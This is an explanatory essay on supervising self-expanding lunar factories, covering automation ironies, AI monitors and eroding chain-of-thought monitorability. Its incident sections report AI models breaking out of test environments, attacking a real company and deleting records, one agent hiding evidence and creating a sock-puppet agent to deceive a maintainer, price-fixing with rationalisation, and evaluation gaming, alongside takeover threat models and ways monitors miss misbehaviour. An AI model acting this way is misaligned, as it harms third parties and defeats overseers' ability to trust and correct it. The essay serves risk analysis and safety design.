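Automation tends to leave people with the tasks that designers could not automate, while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this effect in chemical plants and other process industries. An experienced operator can change a process with a few smooth actions, but physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

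Operators also lose knowledge of a process when they stop running it, because people learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. The plan by Metzger and colleagues could have the same problem, because software takes over from remote operators within about ten years. By then, many supervisors might never have operated a lunar refinery, and those who had would have learned on much older machines.

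A supervisor also needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor called suddenly about one of 31,744 robots has no time for that and must decide with very little information.

Operators cannot realistically watch the system constantly instead. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write down readings, but as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In their review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley also find that people who rely on it too much can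 fail to monitor it properly.

Good automation can hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may keep opening the inlet valve a little further, and the level will look normal until the valve is fully open. By then, the leak may be too large to manage.

Bainbridge suggested that operators spend part of each shift running the process by hand or practise on a simulator. Simulator practice would be fairly easy to arrange for a lunar factory, because Metzger and colleagues already want its operators to work in a simulation of the site. But a simulator can't include faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. An owner whose plant has run smoothly for years may see little reason to pay for it.

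### The distance to the Moon

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of just 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. An operator on Earth could not catch a falling tool or steer a fast vehicle around a rock. Olsen and Goodrich compare delay to neglect, because in both cases the robot has to manage by itself until the next instruction arrives.

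For slower decisions, such as whether to build another furnace, a 2.6-second delay hardly matters. The delay stays the same as the factory grows, but more happens during it. If a million robots each carried out one action a second, they would complete 2.6 million actions between an order from Earth and the first sign of its effect.

The link's data capacity is a more serious limit. In 2013 NASA used a laser to send data from lunar orbit at 622 megabits a second. If video from one robot takes 5 megabits a second, such a link could carry video from 124 robots, and the 992 robots in the example would need eight links. After the plant had doubled ten times, one link would provide each robot with about 600 bits a second, or roughly one line of text every second. Engineers can build faster links, and the factory might make its own antennas. But unless capacity doubled as often as the plant did,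 software on the Moon would have to choose what to send, and people would judge the plant from the software's summaries.

Some lunar sites make contact with Earth harder. The far side of the Moon never faces Earth, so a factory there would need relay satellites, which China has used for its far-side landers since 2018. A relay about 65,000 kilometres beyond the Moon would lengthen a signal's round trip to about 3.4 seconds. At the south pole itself, close to where NASA and China plan their bases, Earth is below the horizon for about half of each month. A factory there would need a relay or a tall mast on high ground, and people would lose contact if it failed.

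### Designs that nobody has reviewed

Supervisors who receive all the data may still not understand it. An AI controller may also design new parts faster than engineers can review them. If 100 engineers each review two designs a day and the controller proposes 2,000 a day, either nine out of ten designs go into production without review or the plant waits for the reviews. Waiting would slow the plant's growth, so an owner who feared falling behind a rival would be tempted to skip the review.

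Some designs are hard to understand however much time a reviewer has. In 1996 the British researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure part of a chip to tell two tones apart. A computer tried random configurations, then kept and varied the best ones over thousands of rounds. The resulting circuit worked, but some of its cells affected the result despite having no visible connection to the rest. The circuit fitted into 100 cells, while a modern chip has billions of transistors.

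The controller that von Tiesenhausen proposed in 1982 would also add to its own program. Some of its program memory starts empty. When a situation arises that the factory's autonomous system cannot handle alone, the controller learns a response, which becomes a fixed part of the program. After some years, people would be supervising a factory that ran partly on programs no person had written. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that people may fail to recognise some of the processes that steer a replicator unless they audit it.

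Freitas and Merkle expect a self-replicating system to be safer if its instructions are less abstract. This conflicts with the need for each person to supervise many robots. An instruction such as "build another furnace" lets one person direct many robots, but it leaves the design, the materials and the sequence of work to the controller. A person who specified every weld would know far more about the furnace but could supervise far fewer robots.

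People can test a part without understanding it. In 2006 NASA flew small antennas, shaped like bent paper clips, that an evolutionary program had designed. Engineers could measure how well the antennas worked without knowing why that shape was good. Testing is useful when a part has a clear job, but less useful for working out what the part is for or how thousands of new parts will behave together.

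Bainbridge instead proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. A self-expanding factory run this way would probably grow more slowly.

### Instruments made by the plant they measure

People on Earth would learn about a lunar factory through its cameras, gauges and computers. At first, all of these would come from Earth. If the factory then made its own, and their number doubled each time the factory doubled in size, fewer than one in a thousand would be from Earth after ten doublings. Supervisors would then depend on the factory for evidence about its products as well as for the products themselves.

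Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, presented a well-known computer science argument about this kind of dependence in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a computer can run. Programmers normally use the old version of a compiler to translate the source code of the new one.

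Thompson described a compiler with a hidden alteration. Whenever it translates a certain program, it adds a flaw, and whenever it translates a compiler, it adds the alteration itself. The alteration can therefore pass from each version of the compiler to the next, even though anyone who reads the source code will find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

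In von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, this would be a fault in the constructor, not the instruction. An inspector would not find it by reading the factory's blueprints, because the factory would not be building exactly what they described.

A similar thing can happen in a factory by accident. Suppose a plant uses its old gauges to make new ones, and each generation is 0.01% longer than the last. After ten generations the error is 0.1%. The plant's parts still fit together, and its current gauges all agree. But a shaft meant to be 50 millimetres thick is now off by 0.05 millimetres, enough to spoil its fit in a bearing from Earth. Vitamin parts can therefore expose errors that the plant's own instruments cannot, and a factory with full closure would lose this check.

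Software can pass on errors in the same way. Von Tiesenhausen's controller uses a stored model as its standard. If that model is wrong and the factory copies it, every new factory will treat the same fault as normal.

Thompson's argument is weaker for machines than for software. A program can copy itself exactly using almost no resources, while a hidden function in a machine uses material and power. Small variations in manufacturing might also remove a precise flaw after a few generations. People can also inspect the machines with instruments brought from outside.

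The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed that a second, independent compiler can expose the flaw that Thompson described. A programmer uses it to rebuild the suspect compiler from source code, then checks whether the result matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. An inspector with scales from Earth would have a similar advantage, but the comparison would be less strict because two machined parts are never exactly alike.

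The argument is strongest for chips. They run software, and checking billions of transistors one by one is slow and usually destroys the chip. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, the lunar factory starts making its own chips in the fifth generation, so from then on it could make even the computers used to monitor it.

### AI systems as monitors

AI systems could do much of the watching instead. Copies of a monitoring program can multiply along with the robots. They do not get bored, and if they run on the Moon, they can respond without waiting for signals from Earth. With enough computers, they could check every robot every 31 minutes, however large the plant became.

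Supervisors would still have to handle the cases that the monitors referred to them. After ten doublings, 32 supervisors could handle only one check in 1,024, so the monitors would have to settle the rest. If the monitors raised a false alarm in one check in 500, the supervisors would receive twice as many cases as they could handle. Each further doubling would halve the acceptable rate of false alarms. The supervisors would also not learn of faults that the monitors missed.

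AI developers already typically have one of the most capable AI agents monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The monitor reviews the other agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which that agent reasons before it acts. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

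Reading an agent's chain of thought is useful because the agent may write down a harmful intention before acting on it. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AISI, May 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that today's oversight methods depend on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act.

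A summary by Taylor (2026) describes more than 20 ways human oversight could weaken. AI systems now reason and store memories largely in text, but future ones may use forms that people cannot read. Experts disagreed about whether systems that reason without text will replace those that use it. Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model, but the more advanced techniques for this are not yet mature enough to make up for losing the ability to read a system's reasoning and memories.

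A monitor that sees only a system's actions works best when harmful actions are obvious, and in a factory they often would not be. A robot milling a steel bracket makes the same movements whatever the bracket is for, so a monitor might need to read the controller's reasoning to tell an approved project from an unapproved one. Losing readable reasoning could therefore matter even more in a factory than in an office.

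More recent results suggest that the erosion has begun. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on UK AISI's tests of leading models before their release. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Taylor also describes evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, as a growing threat that already puts the validity of some audits in doubt. If a controller can tell a test from real work, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will run a factory.

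Current monitoring is still worth having. Taylor's personal view in May was that oversight was "pretty decent", though perhaps much easier than it would be later. The tests involved general-purpose AI models, and a factory controller with a narrower job might be easier to monitor. The findings support using AI monitors and regularly checking that they still work, especially if the plant is growing.

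That check is hard for people to do. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that owners install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it does the job well. A second AI system could help, but if it comes from the same developer as the controller, both may miss the same problems. If it runs on chips that the factory made, it also depends on the plant it is supposed to monitor.

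An independent monitor would need to come from a different developer and run on chips from Earth. If one imported computer could monitor 1,000 robots, a factory that started with 1,000 robots would need about 1,000 computers after ten doublings and 2,000 after eleven. The owner would have to keep paying to send more, even if the factory no longer needed anything else from Earth.

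## What could go wrong if nobody is watching closely?

Nobody has built a self-expanding factory, so nobody has seen one fail. The evidence about how one might fail comes from biology, ordinary factories, thought experiments and AI systems that do other work. It suggests five ways in which a poorly supervised factory could cause serious harm:

- The controller could follow a badly stated target too literally.
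- Copying errors could produce machines that multiply faster than the ones people wanted.
- An AI controller could act on aims that its owners did not intend.
- The owners could make weapons in secret or use the factory to seize power.
- Outsiders could corrupt the files that describe what the factory builds.

### A target taken literally

The 1980 NASA team imagined an obedient bulldozer driver with no common sense. If told to drive into the parking lot, the driver does so even when it is full of cars. Freitas and Gilbreath used the example to explain why machines should do what is good for people even when people have forgotten to specify it.

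An order to a factory would leave out much of what the owner wants. Suppose an owner tells the controller to build as many tons of machinery as possible by the end of the year. The controller could make every frame thicker than necessary, put off repairs until January and use up the spare parts, and the owner would see excellent figures all year. Some Soviet factories did much the same when planners set their targets by weight. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that the country's chandeliers were as heavy as possible. Overweight machines in a lunar factory would be harder to notice than overweight chandeliers, because few people would see them.

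Other harms might be too small to notice at any one plant. Freitas and Gilbreath warned that slight gas leaks from millions of lunar factories could create an atmosphere thick enough to disrupt mass drivers and any process that needs a vacuum. The Moon's natural atmosphere weighs a few tens of tons at most. If a million plants each lost a kilogram of gas a day, they would release 1,000 tons a day, although some of it would escape into space. If a controller's target covered only output, repairing the leaks would not count toward it.

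A target can also be right at first and become wrong later. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which a wartime network of automatic factories keeps consuming minerals because the survivors cannot tell it that the war is over. Each factory stays within its own area, but nothing limits the network as a whole.

Software trained to meet a goal sometimes does so in ways nobody wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

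AI systems now understand instructions far better than the bulldozer driver does, which is the main reason for optimism. A current system would probably ask about the cars. The 1980 team expected this to help, and listed common sense and intelligence among the qualities a robot would need to avoid harming people. But Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in a business test and found reasons to justify it, even though it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. A capable controller would therefore probably avoid crude mistakes, but it might still find reasons to take a harmful shortcut.

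### Machines that only copy themselves

Freitas and Gilbreath also considered what would happen if machines passed program changes on to their copies. They called the subject the "sociobiology of machines", after the study of how evolution shapes the social behaviour of animals. It is hard to show which genes, if any, cause an animal's behaviour, but a machine's behaviour comes from its program, which its copies inherit. If one machine began to copy itself and neglect its other work, its descendants could come to dominate.

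Suppose that normal units spend part of their time making products, so their number grows 1.5-fold a year. A variant makes only copies of itself and grows 2-fold. Each year, the number of variants per normal unit rises by a factor of 2/1.5, or 4/3. If the variant starts at one in a million, it draws level when

(4/3)<sup>t</sup> = 1,000,000

which gives t = ln 1,000,000 / ln (4/3), or about 48 years.

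| Year | Variant's share of all units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 24 | 0.1% |
| 36 | 3% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 60 | 97% |

The variant stays rare for decades and then takes over quickly, but a population of a million factories would probably run out of land before that happened. Normal units would reach 3 billion in about 20 years, enough of NASA's seeds to cover the Moon, and the variant's share would still be only 0.03%. A variant that appeared among the first 1,000 units would match the normal units in number after 24 years, at about 17 million each. Early copies therefore deserve the closest inspection, because an error in one of them has the most time and space to spread.

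Laboratory experiments have produced replicators that do little except copy themselves. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put the genetic material of a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. The molecules no longer had to infect cells, and those that copied fastest left the most descendants. After 74 transfers, the molecules were 83% shorter and could no longer infect anything. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray ran a similar experiment with computer programs. He started with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Random changes soon produced parasites with 45 instructions, which copied themselves by using their neighbours' code.

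Freitas and Gilbreath took the reasoning further. Suppose a machine happens to repair machines like itself and dismantle others. Its type will become more common, even if no programmer wanted machines to favour their own kind. A machine outside the group could then benefit from faking the signal that identifies members, because it would be repaired without repairing others and could use the resources it saved to make more copies of itself. Machines that can detect the fake would gain an advantage in turn. Helping unrelated machines could also spread, if the machines last a long time, stay in contact and depend on one another. These changes would take many generations and a lot of variation, and the evidence for them is an analogy with animals.

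Biology also provides the best argument against this kind of takeover. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that if copying is too inaccurate, errors build up faster than selection can remove them and the original design is lost, which biologists call an *error catastrophe*. In NASA's second design, each factory builds three copies and then stops copying. If only 30% of the copies could copy themselves, 1,000 factories would produce 900 working successors, those would produce 810, and the line would eventually die out.

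The description of NASA's seed takes up 272 billion bits. With one error per billion bits, every copy would contain about 272 errors. Most random changes to a complicated machine make it worse, so the errors would usually break something, such as a furnace, rather than make the factory multiply faster. Designers could strengthen this effect by encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it, as Freitas and Merkle recommend. They also argue that a replicator can be designed so it cannot survive mutation.

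The error catastrophe argument works well for random damage but is weaker for changes that leave the machine working. A factory can stop making products and still be able to copy itself, just as Spiegelman's molecules could still be copied after they lost the ability to infect. A controller that adds to its own program, as von Tiesenhausen's would, can also introduce changes, and error-correcting codes would preserve harmful additions as faithfully as useful ones. A fast-copying variant is therefore more likely to come from a program update than from a damaged file.

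### A controller with aims of its own

Developers train an AI model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may learn aims that earned high scores in training but differ from what its owners want. For example, a controller that did better in training whenever it had more computing power might keep adding computers to a factory long after it had enough for production.

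Nobody has seen this happen in a factory. The closest evidence is from cybersecurity tests in 2026, when AI models got into real computer systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and its September assessment added a fourth incident. In each Anthropic case, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

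| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | It decided that the internet was a replica, later realised its mistake and stopped |
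| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared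 with about 30% for two newer models.

A lunar controller could easily make the same mistake about whether its surroundings were real. Its developers would probably train it in simulations of the site, because practice on the Moon would be slow and expensive. If it later mistook the real Moon for another simulation, it might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The incidents also show how long a problem can go unnoticed. The fourth took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. In that time, a factory that doubled every year would grow by half. Anthropic also tested several kinds of monitor and found that those that can block an action as it happens would have caught this behaviour reliably. But one that checks a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to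 treat the systems as simulated.

However, these incidents are weak evidence of independent aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models behaved more like the bulldozer driver than like a controller with plans of its own. Anthropic made the models it was assessing, but it has agreed to let METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, investigate independently.

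*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a separate case, a British government test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appears to cover the same incident, in which the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Even in this case, the agent seems to have lied to complete its assigned challenge.

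Field's account comes from a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%.

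Neither Anthropic's assessment nor Christiano's warning is about factories. Christiano's figures are also personal judgements about an event that has never happened. They still deserve some weight, partly because he used to be more optimistic. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

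### Owners who want weapons or power

A factory can be dangerous even when its machines work perfectly and its controller obeys every order. A plant that makes its own machine tools could use them to make weapons, and switching might require little more than new design files. It would also have few workers who could refuse, go on strike or talk to a journalist.

Suppose a plant makes 12,000 tons of goods in its first year, doubles its output every year and secretly diverts 2% to arms. It diverts 240 tons in the first year and 3,840 in the fifth. The five-year total is 7,440 tons, enough for 744,000 drones of 10 kilograms each. The diverted share never changes, so a supervisor who looked only for sudden changes would see nothing unusual.

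Ordinary car factories switched to making weapons in the Second World War, but they needed new equipment and many workers to do it. Freitas and Gilbreath thought that fighting machines might make small wars more common, because the machines would be cheap and their owners would risk few lives. They also said such weapons might make war too horrible to contemplate.

Binder argues that automated industry would let a country with a small population field far more firepower than a much more populous one. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. If people consume half of the output, Binder's doubling time rises to 20 months and the same lead means about 2.3 times the production.

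The leading country in AI might come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether it could do so through economic growth alone, but calls the idea "speculative and tentative". In their podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They also discuss why authoritarian governments might do better at building automated industry, even if they were slower to develop the AI.

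Automation could also shift power from citizens to rulers within a country. Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. Binder points out that rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate." A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need even fewer people, including fewer police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

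Both arguments have exceptions. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, partly because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Binder also accepts that the same machines could build houses and hospitals, and that the main constraints would be political. Between countries, nuclear weapons limit what an industrial lead can achieve, because having four times as many drones would not protect a country from a rival's nuclear missiles. Rivals would also probably notice such fast growth and respond before the leader was far ahead. But nuclear weapons would not stop a ruler from using automated forces at home.

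### Corrupted design files

A factory builds what its design files describe, so an outsider who alters a file can change every part made from it afterward without going near the site. Freitas and Gilbreath asked how a lunar industry would detect false signals, foreign machines and software viruses, but did not propose an answer.

Researchers have since tested this kind of attack on a small scale. In *dr0wned* (2017), Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues broke into a computer that held the design for a drone's propeller. They changed the design to leave thin gaps inside the propeller where the blades join the hub, then let the owner's 3D printer make it. The finished part looked normal, but it broke less than two minutes into a flight and the drone crashed.

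Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment site until some of them broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, even though staff at the site could walk up to the machines.

The damage could spread much further in a factory that builds its own equipment. Suppose an attacker weakens a bearing in the design for a lathe, and the bearing cracks after three years of use. If the number of lathes doubles every year, seven out of eight will contain the weak bearing by the time the first one cracks. Those lathes will also have made parts for other machines, perhaps less accurately as the bearings wore.

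The attacker could also be an AI system. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that fifteen outside systems installed, so a factory that took updates from public software libraries would face the same danger.

Digital signatures are a cheap defence. The owner adds a code to each approved file, and the machines reject any file that no longer matches its code. Engineers can also break a few finished parts to test their strength. These measures would stop an attack that altered a file after approval, as long as the machines that check the codes were secure. They would not help if someone changed the design before the owner signed it or stole the owner's signing key. A controller with permission to redesign parts also needs a way to approve its own changes, which an attacker could try to use too. Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, compared the problem to living cells' constant battle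 against viruses that hijack them.

### What a factory adds to a software failure

Most of these things can go wrong with software alone, but physical production makes the consequences harder to reverse because machines last. A developer who finds a fault in a program can often send a corrected version to every computer within hours. If 10,000 robots have bad motors, someone has to make and fit 10,000 new ones. If an AI controller builds a power station without permission, people can delete the controller, but whoever takes over the site will still have the power station.

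Automated production can also remove the need for human workers. An AI system with unintended aims that took over a data centre would still depend on people to generate its electricity, replace broken equipment and make new chips, so they could stop it by refusing to work. A self-expanding factory with full closure could do those jobs itself. An owner who wanted to seize power with such a factory would also need fewer people to cooperate.

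Factories can also provide military strength. Software can steal money, shut down networks and spread lies, but defending a site or holding territory takes equipment. In Christiano's definition of a takeover, people who tried to stop the AI systems would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. AI systems might gain that much power by persuading people to fight for them or by capturing people's weapons, and with a factory they could make weapons themselves.

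### Slow, visible, dependent and easy to disable

Sceptics can reply that a factory is relatively easy to control because large machines take a long time to build. Most estimates put the doubling time at a year or two. Slow growth makes copying errors easier to contain, since a variant would need decades to take over and people could compare copies with the original at any time. It also gives people time to correct a badly stated target. Slow growth does little against sabotage, which can break a machine at once, or against owners who do not want to stop.

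Factories are also hard to hide. The seed in NASA's design grows into a disc 120 metres across, and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which has photographed the Moon since 2009, can take pictures in which each pixel covers about half a metre. People would therefore have a good chance of noticing unplanned expansion, whether caused by a copying error or an AI controller. Satellite images would only partly help detect secret weapons production, because they can show a new building but not whether the machines inside are making pumps or missiles.

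Dependence on imports could limit growth more firmly, because a factory that needs chips from Earth cannot finish more robots than it has chips for. This limit applies both to a variant that copies itself quickly and to an AI controller with unintended aims, unless the controller can get more chips by tricking or paying someone. It does not restrain the factory's owners, who can buy more chips, and it disappears if the factory starts making its own.

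Large machines should also be fairly easy to disable. Freitas and Gilbreath pointed out that a factory would distribute energy from a central supply, unlike an animal, which produces it in every cell. A signal from Earth could therefore cut the power to one factory or to all of them. This would stop a controller that followed its instructions too literally, a spreading copying error or a corrupted design, if people noticed the problem. Whether it would work against an AI controller or the factory's owners depends on whether the AI would resist and who holds the switch. The argument is much weaker for small machines. The 1980 team thought that a large population of replicators weighing about 100 kilograms to 10 tons might become almost impossible to control unless people had limited its growth from the start.

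Freitas and Merkle add that people have lived with self-replicating things, such as yeast and cattle, for thousands of years. This experience is mainly reassuring about copying errors, since farmers and brewers routinely discard strains that turn out badly. But it also includes failures. In 1935 Australian scientists released about 100 cane toads, brought from Hawaii, to eat beetles in sugar cane fields. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million toads. A dairy herd is much easier to manage because the farmer controls its food, fences and breeding.

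## Can a limit on replication be built into the machines?

Engineers have looked for ways to design a factory that would stop copying itself at a planned size, even if people were paying little attention. Some proposals limit the number of copies directly. Others make copying depend on a material or an instruction that people can withhold.

### A cut-off and a mule

The 1980 NASA team proposed a cut-off command. A factory's instructions would allow a fixed number of generations, count down as each was completed, and end copying after the last. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested choosing the number according to how much people needed and by when. For example, making 51,200 tons of goods a year would take 512 factories that each make 100 tons, which simple doubling would produce in nine generations. They doubted early factories would exceed their orders, because engineers might "have their hands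 full" just keeping the factories on schedule.

The team also described a "mule", a factory that makes goods quickly but lacks some software or process it needs to copy itself. The reason was partly commercial. Suppose a company leases a factory to a foreign customer, and the factory builds a second one from the customer's soil. The company and the customer would have to agree on who owns the second factory, and after a few generations the contracts would become very complicated. Selling a factory that cannot copy itself avoids this problem. But Freitas and Gilbreath warned that mules would create a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restore their ability to replicate. They found it hard to see how any government or company could contain the technology for long.

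That worry is reasonable, because American farmers have used unofficial software to get around the locks on their John Deere tractors. A factory that can copy itself would be worth far more than a tractor repair. A missing program is also the easiest part to smuggle in. A factory that could not copy itself because it lacked a heavy chemical plant would be harder to convert, although a versatile one might be able to build the plant if someone supplied the drawings.

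Crop scientists have tried to build a similar limit into plants. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator" genes, meant to stop modified crops from spreading into nearby fields, had only limited success. A later design for tobacco uses two genes, one that stops seeds from germinating and one that switches the first off. The plant can still fertilise itself, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot germinate.

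For machines much smaller than factories, the NASA team considered limits based on crowding. A machine could become infertile when it had too many neighbours, or report to a central site for dismantling. People could also release predator machines that take others apart, though these would need careful control too. If a million machines double every year, predators would have to dismantle about 690,000 a year to hold the number steady. If each predator dismantled one machine a day, that would take 1,900 predators, and twice as many if people waited a year to start.

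### Six measures for a lunar factory

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben proposed six safeguards for the self-replicating lunar factory that Ellery's group in Canada is developing. Eiben is a computer scientist who studies how robots could evolve. The two modelled their plan on the layered air defences of Britain's Royal Navy, in which an attacker that gets past one layer meets another.

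| Measure | What it denies the machines |
|---|---|
| Central manufacture | The ability to build more machines, which only one plant has |
| Withheld salt | Sodium and chlorine from Earth |
| Withheld metals | Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from one lunar site |
| Fixed neural weights | Learning while at work |
| Receive-only communication | The use of one another's computers |
| Error-correcting codes | Accidental changes to their instructions, and so evolution |

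Central manufacture would give people the most control. One plant would build every machine, and closing it would stop all production, although existing machines would keep running. Ellery and Eiben rejected this as impractical because it removes the main benefit of self-replication. A central plant that builds two machines in each production period would have built 26 after 13 periods. If every machine could also build two in each period, there would be about 1.59 million.

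### Withholding salt and metals

Ordinary salt, sodium chloride, is useful as a control because the Moon has little chlorine and the planned factory would need chlorine for much of its chemistry. The factory would turn the salt into other chemicals for processing lunar minerals.

| Chemical made with salt | What the factory does with it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrochloric acid | Separates aluminium compounds and silica from rock | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, and so electric motors; clear glass |
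| Hydrochloric acid | Makes silicones from methanol and silicon | Flexible plastics and lubricating oils |
| Hydrochloric acid | Treats other minerals to make clay and magnesium chloride | Drilling mud and the binder that holds shaped regolith together |
| Calcium chloride | Forms the molten bath in which electricity strips oxygen from metal ores | Refining of iron, titanium, aluminium and other metals |
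| Sodium carbonate | Helps to make quartz crystals and extract selenium | Pressure sensors and light sensors |

The loss of motors alone would prevent the factory from building robots, pumps or machine tools.

However, the finished machines contain little of the salt, and the factory recovers much of it. One reaction in the design turns potassium chloride and sodium nitrate back into salt, and others release hydrochloric acid for reuse. A factory could therefore run for some time after shipments stopped. Each new factory would need its own supply, so withholding salt should limit the number of factories more reliably than it would shut down existing ones. An owner who had stockpiled salt could keep building until the stock ran out.

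Lunar soil does contain chlorine, but only a few tens of parts per million. At 30 parts per million, a factory would have to process about 33,000 tons of soil to collect one ton of chlorine, even with perfect recovery. The 1980 team estimated that a 100-ton seed would process at most 1,400 tons of soil a year to get more than 90% of its materials. At that rate, collecting a ton of chlorine would take about 24 years. Copying would therefore still be possible if salt were withheld, but it would be very slow unless the machines found a richer deposit. Ellery and Eiben note that the method would not work on Mars.

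The other kill switch is on the Moon, where tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from asteroid metal at a single site near the south pole. Ellery and Eiben planned to use vacuum tubes instead of chips because the factory could make them from a few materials. Each tube has a tungsten part that emits electrons, nickel parts that collect and control them, and wires made of an alloy containing nickel and cobalt. Without these four elements, the factory could not make new controllers, light sensors, motor magnets or the hard steel for its cutting tools.

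People who controlled this mine could stop the supply without waiting until a shipment from Earth was due. But Ellery and Eiben warned that a central supply point would become a traffic bottleneck as factories multiplied. The obvious solution is to open a second mine, but people would then have to control both.

Salt and the four metals play the same role as vitamin parts, and Freitas and Merkle call a design that depends on such supplies a vitamin architecture. SpaceX's plan to send chips from Earth would create a similar limit, whether or not the company intends it as a safeguard. Keeping such a limit costs money because every import needs a rocket, and the owner would give up the savings that Metzger and colleagues expected from making chips on the Moon.

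### Controllers that cannot learn

A neural network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next, and learning changes them. In Ellery and Eiben's design, engineers train the controller's neural network in advance, and a 3D printer builds it as an electrical circuit with fixed weights, so the controller should behave the same way throughout its life.

They chose neural circuits partly because vacuum tubes are bulky and even a modest conventional processor has about 2,200 logic gates. A modern one has hundreds of millions. They had built a two-neuron circuit that steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. Even a nematode worm has 302 neurons, so the circuit was very far from one that could run a factory.

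Printed circuits also pose a practical difficulty. They vary slightly, so each needs some adjustment after manufacture, and adjusting the weights is a form of learning. Engineers could perhaps allow a short adjustment period and then lock the circuit.

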